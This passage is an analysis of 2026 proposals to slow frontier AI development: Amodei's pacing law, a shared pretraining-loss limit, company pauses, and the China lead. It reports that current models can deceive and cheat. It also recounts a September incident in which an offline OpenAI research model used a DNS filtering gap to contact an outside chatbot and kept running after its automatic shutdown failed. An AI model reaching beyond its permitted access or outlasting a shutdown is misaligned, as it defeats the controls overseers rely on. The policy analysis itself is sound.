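Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study that behaviour directly. He believes another year or two of work on alignment (making models act as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. This is the least certain premise, since nobody has measured how much a year of research improves safety.

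On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too intelligent for people to understand, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They assume that people can control only what they understand. They also assume that keeping control matters even if an AI would make good decisions, which anyone willing to defer to a wiser system will reject.

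A third argument for slowing AI is that it will replace workers faster than they can find other jobs, while most of the gains go to other people. Slowing frontier models is a poor remedy because employers are still learning to use the models they already have, so jobs could keep disappearing for years after capabilities stopped improving. Retraining, or taxes that redistribute the gains, would address the harm more directly.

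Authors object that companies trained models on their work without asking. If training requires consent, the wrong has been done by the time training ends, however safe the model is. But a company that licensed every text could still develop AI as fast as it liked, so the objection supports requiring permission and payment more than slowing down.

### What a delay would cost

Delay also postpones whatever good AI does. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a longer wait for cures would put more families in that position.

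A simple calculation shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for a fixed period, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them. A delay is then worthwhile if:

**reduction in the chance of catastrophe > years of delay ÷ years of benefits**

If AI would bring 50 years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points. For a six-week delay, the threshold is about a quarter of a point. These thresholds are low for anyone who takes the risk seriously. But the calculation treats lives as interchangeable, which people who would die during the delay have good reason to reject. A delay also doesn't help if a less careful rival takes the lead.

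Many critics distrust the people asking for rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that the regulation Amodei wants would rely on evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Others read his September essay as marketing for the company's share sale, a view Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Commercial motives don't make an argument wrong, though, and Anthropic's lobbying is a better test of the company's sincerity.

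Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), that bill was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has since promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities.

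### Amodei's two essays

The September essay proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

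In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) moved from voluntary steps to legislation and set out five principles. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) and Common Dreams describe what those principles would require.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess the risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally |
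| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside each company check its safety practices |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor |
| Pacing | Companies cannot pass set levels of capability until their safeguards have improved to match |

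The powers to block training and internal use matter most for the speed of progress, because a laboratory can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Most existing safety rules apply to models that companies sell.

The waiting period addresses that loop directly. Three of Anthropic's models finished training between July and October 2026, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could leave its research agents running on a model one or two generations old, which would slow the loop without stopping it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers the proposed waits too short and thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

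Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the law. Zvi supports both positions but doubts that mandatory risk reports and audits would have much force. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53, a California law, and keeps another for its own decisions.

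### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki's plan, published eight days earlier, relies on agreement among developers. They would choose a level of pretraining loss, combined with other measures, and promise not to pass it until safety research reached a stated goal. They would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki's example of a goal is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

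A limit on loss has one clear advantage over a limit on compute, because loss also reflects better training methods. A METR employee quoted by Zvi makes this point, saying that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A company could stay under a compute limit for years and still build far stronger models.

OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, but Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five to nine times as much compute, assuming the 2020 scaling exponent and no floor on loss. If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, developers would get there in six to eight months. This rough estimate suggests that an agreement negotiated over several years would come too late for a limit in that range.

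Jared Kaplan objects that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, so a company that had stopped at the limit could still make its models much more capable. The other measures in Pachocki's plan would have to cover those gains, and companies would also need a common test for loss.

Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman's essay, which adopts the same approach, doesn't say who would verify compliance, what the penalty for breaking the agreement would be, or what specific role governments would have. A company that expected its rivals to cheat would have little reason to stop.

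### Those who want a full stop and those who want no slowdown

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar think pacing is too weak. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project give a technical reason for stopping. They argue that nobody can reliably tell which models are dangerous, so if regulators approved models one at a time, their approval could make unsafe work look safe. The same objection applies to OpenAI's plan, because developers would have to judge whether their own safeguards were good enough to pass each limit.

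Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". If it is infeasible only because China would continue, a treaty that China kept would remove that objection. But even a perfect treaty would not make a pause desirable if the benefits of AI are too valuable to delay. Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, which would leave chips unsold, most of them Nvidia's. He has said that laboratories unable to control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). On this view, bad management at particular companies caused the incidents of 2026, so there is no reason to slow the careful ones. Amodei replies that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

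Governments were not keen either. President Trump rejected Amodei's call in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's president, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

### The pauses of 2026

Companies did slow some of their work.

| Company and date | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
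| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for its next frontier model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, for a new model | Use of the model for capability research | 14 days |

The August pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two-week pause ended. Many other jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI called the costs and delays to its research significant.

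In September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, which translates website names into addresses, and used it to query an outside chatbot for help with a question. An alert went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a new run. It has since built a system that can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

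OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year. At the rate of progress in the first half of 2026, the best public ECI score would rise by about one point in that time, which is too little to show up in benchmark data. OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost", which is believable because its main rival is so close.

Some of the new safeguards add more expense than delay. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference. Even if all the company's compute needed an extra 20%, effective compute growing 30-fold a year would offset the increase in about three weeks. The effect of slower releases is harder to estimate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back for safety reasons, and describes new reviews that slow later releases.

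Anthropic's delay is the longest. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, which a thief could copy. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

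METR found that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, and a six-week delay is modest by comparison. If all progress stopped for six weeks and ran at 1.9 times the old pace for the other 46, the year's average would still be about 1.7 times that pace. Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although other news may have contributed.

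Anthropic's 14-day wait, its voluntary version of the speed limit, is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for the law. Such a short wait is consistent with his argument that a company acting alone cannot realistically go much slower than its rivals, but it also means Anthropic has given up very little.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have started pretraining in November, or whether its new secure computers would have been ready by then. They also cannot confirm that a paused laboratory stopped everything it said it had. Companies face the same problem with one another. OpenAI says it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

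OpenAI's account of the September incident is fairly credible, because a company inventing a pause for publicity would be unlikely to add that its automatic shutdown had failed. There is less independent evidence for Anthropic's delay.

Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem. Amodei compares them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. Evaluators could see training schedules and internal records that a company would never publish. But Zvi finds that they have so far had less access than employees, partly because laboratories want to protect trade secrets. METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic ran into the same difficulty.

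### Whether China would take the lead

The most common objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese laboratories would continue at the same speed and overtake American ones. The newsletter ChinaTalk tests this by examining how much Chinese progress depends on American work. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American laboratories.

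The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, and past trends suggest this alone should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 months of that through distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chinese developers also copy proven methods and save money by buying training data after its price has fallen.

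These numbers are rough. A ChinaTalk article estimates that the true gap is about two months wider than release dates suggest, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months. However, the no-copying estimate may be too high. A 13-month lead from 16 times the compute implies that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. If it grows 30-fold a year, the same compute advantage gives a lead of only about ten months.

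Even so, the estimates help show how long the United States could pause before China took the lead. If American laboratories stopped improving their models, Chinese developers could catch up in six or seven months by continuing to study the existing ones. To go further, they would have to make their own discoveries with far less compute. Without American models to study, they would not have reached the American level until about month 13. On this simple reading, the United States could pause for most of a year before China moved clearly ahead. Stolen models or better access to chips would shorten that time.

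A partial slowdown would shorten the lead by less. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about three months of the 13-month lead. If American laboratories gave up half their compute, they would lose about three months of that lead.

Delaying releases might not shrink the lead over Chinese developers, because they would also have to wait for new models to copy. But delays would not slow the growth of capabilities, since a company could still use its unreleased models for research. Elon Musk, who endorsed Amodei's first essay, thinks that research is unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

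American companies are trying to make copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects copiers to find workarounds. Customers can still see the code an agent writes and many of the actions it takes. Chinese laboratories seem to have copied most in agentic coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

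The objection about China is therefore a strong one against a long pause, but it carries little weight against a six-week delay. Competition among the leading American companies is more pressing, since they are rarely more than a few months apart. A rule that bound all of them would largely remove that problem. They may not be able to agree on one privately, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output, and their public support for slowing down has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

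### Law and public pressure

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults hold that view and 8% think development is too slow. Concern grew after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the danger of AI. His resignation doesn't explain either of OpenAI's pauses, because the first came in August and the second followed a specific security failure. Public pressure may have influenced Anthropic's later delay, though there is no direct evidence of that. Voters have had a clearer effect on data centres.

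US policy has placed some new burdens on AI companies without visibly slowing development. On 29 September, the White House released a voluntary accord signed by Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it created no new legal duties. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set a common test or appoint a common auditor. The leading laboratories were already testing their models, so the accord mainly adds oversight. In November, Trump still opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

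The European Union has amended its AI Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit decisions. They will make it more expensive to sell AI for those purposes in Europe, but they don't limit how fast a company can train a better model.

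Copyright lawsuits have cost AI developers money but have barely slowed them. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final court approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That is about a quarter of what the company spent on research compute in the first half of 2026. In June 2025, two California judges accepted AI training as fair use, which needs no permission, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal. A federal appeals court ruled against a legal search company in September 2026 but distinguished its tool from generative AI. Authors and news publishers are still suing OpenAI and Microsoft. If they won a ruling that training requires permission, developers might have to license the plaintiffs' text or retrain their models without it, which could slow AI development.
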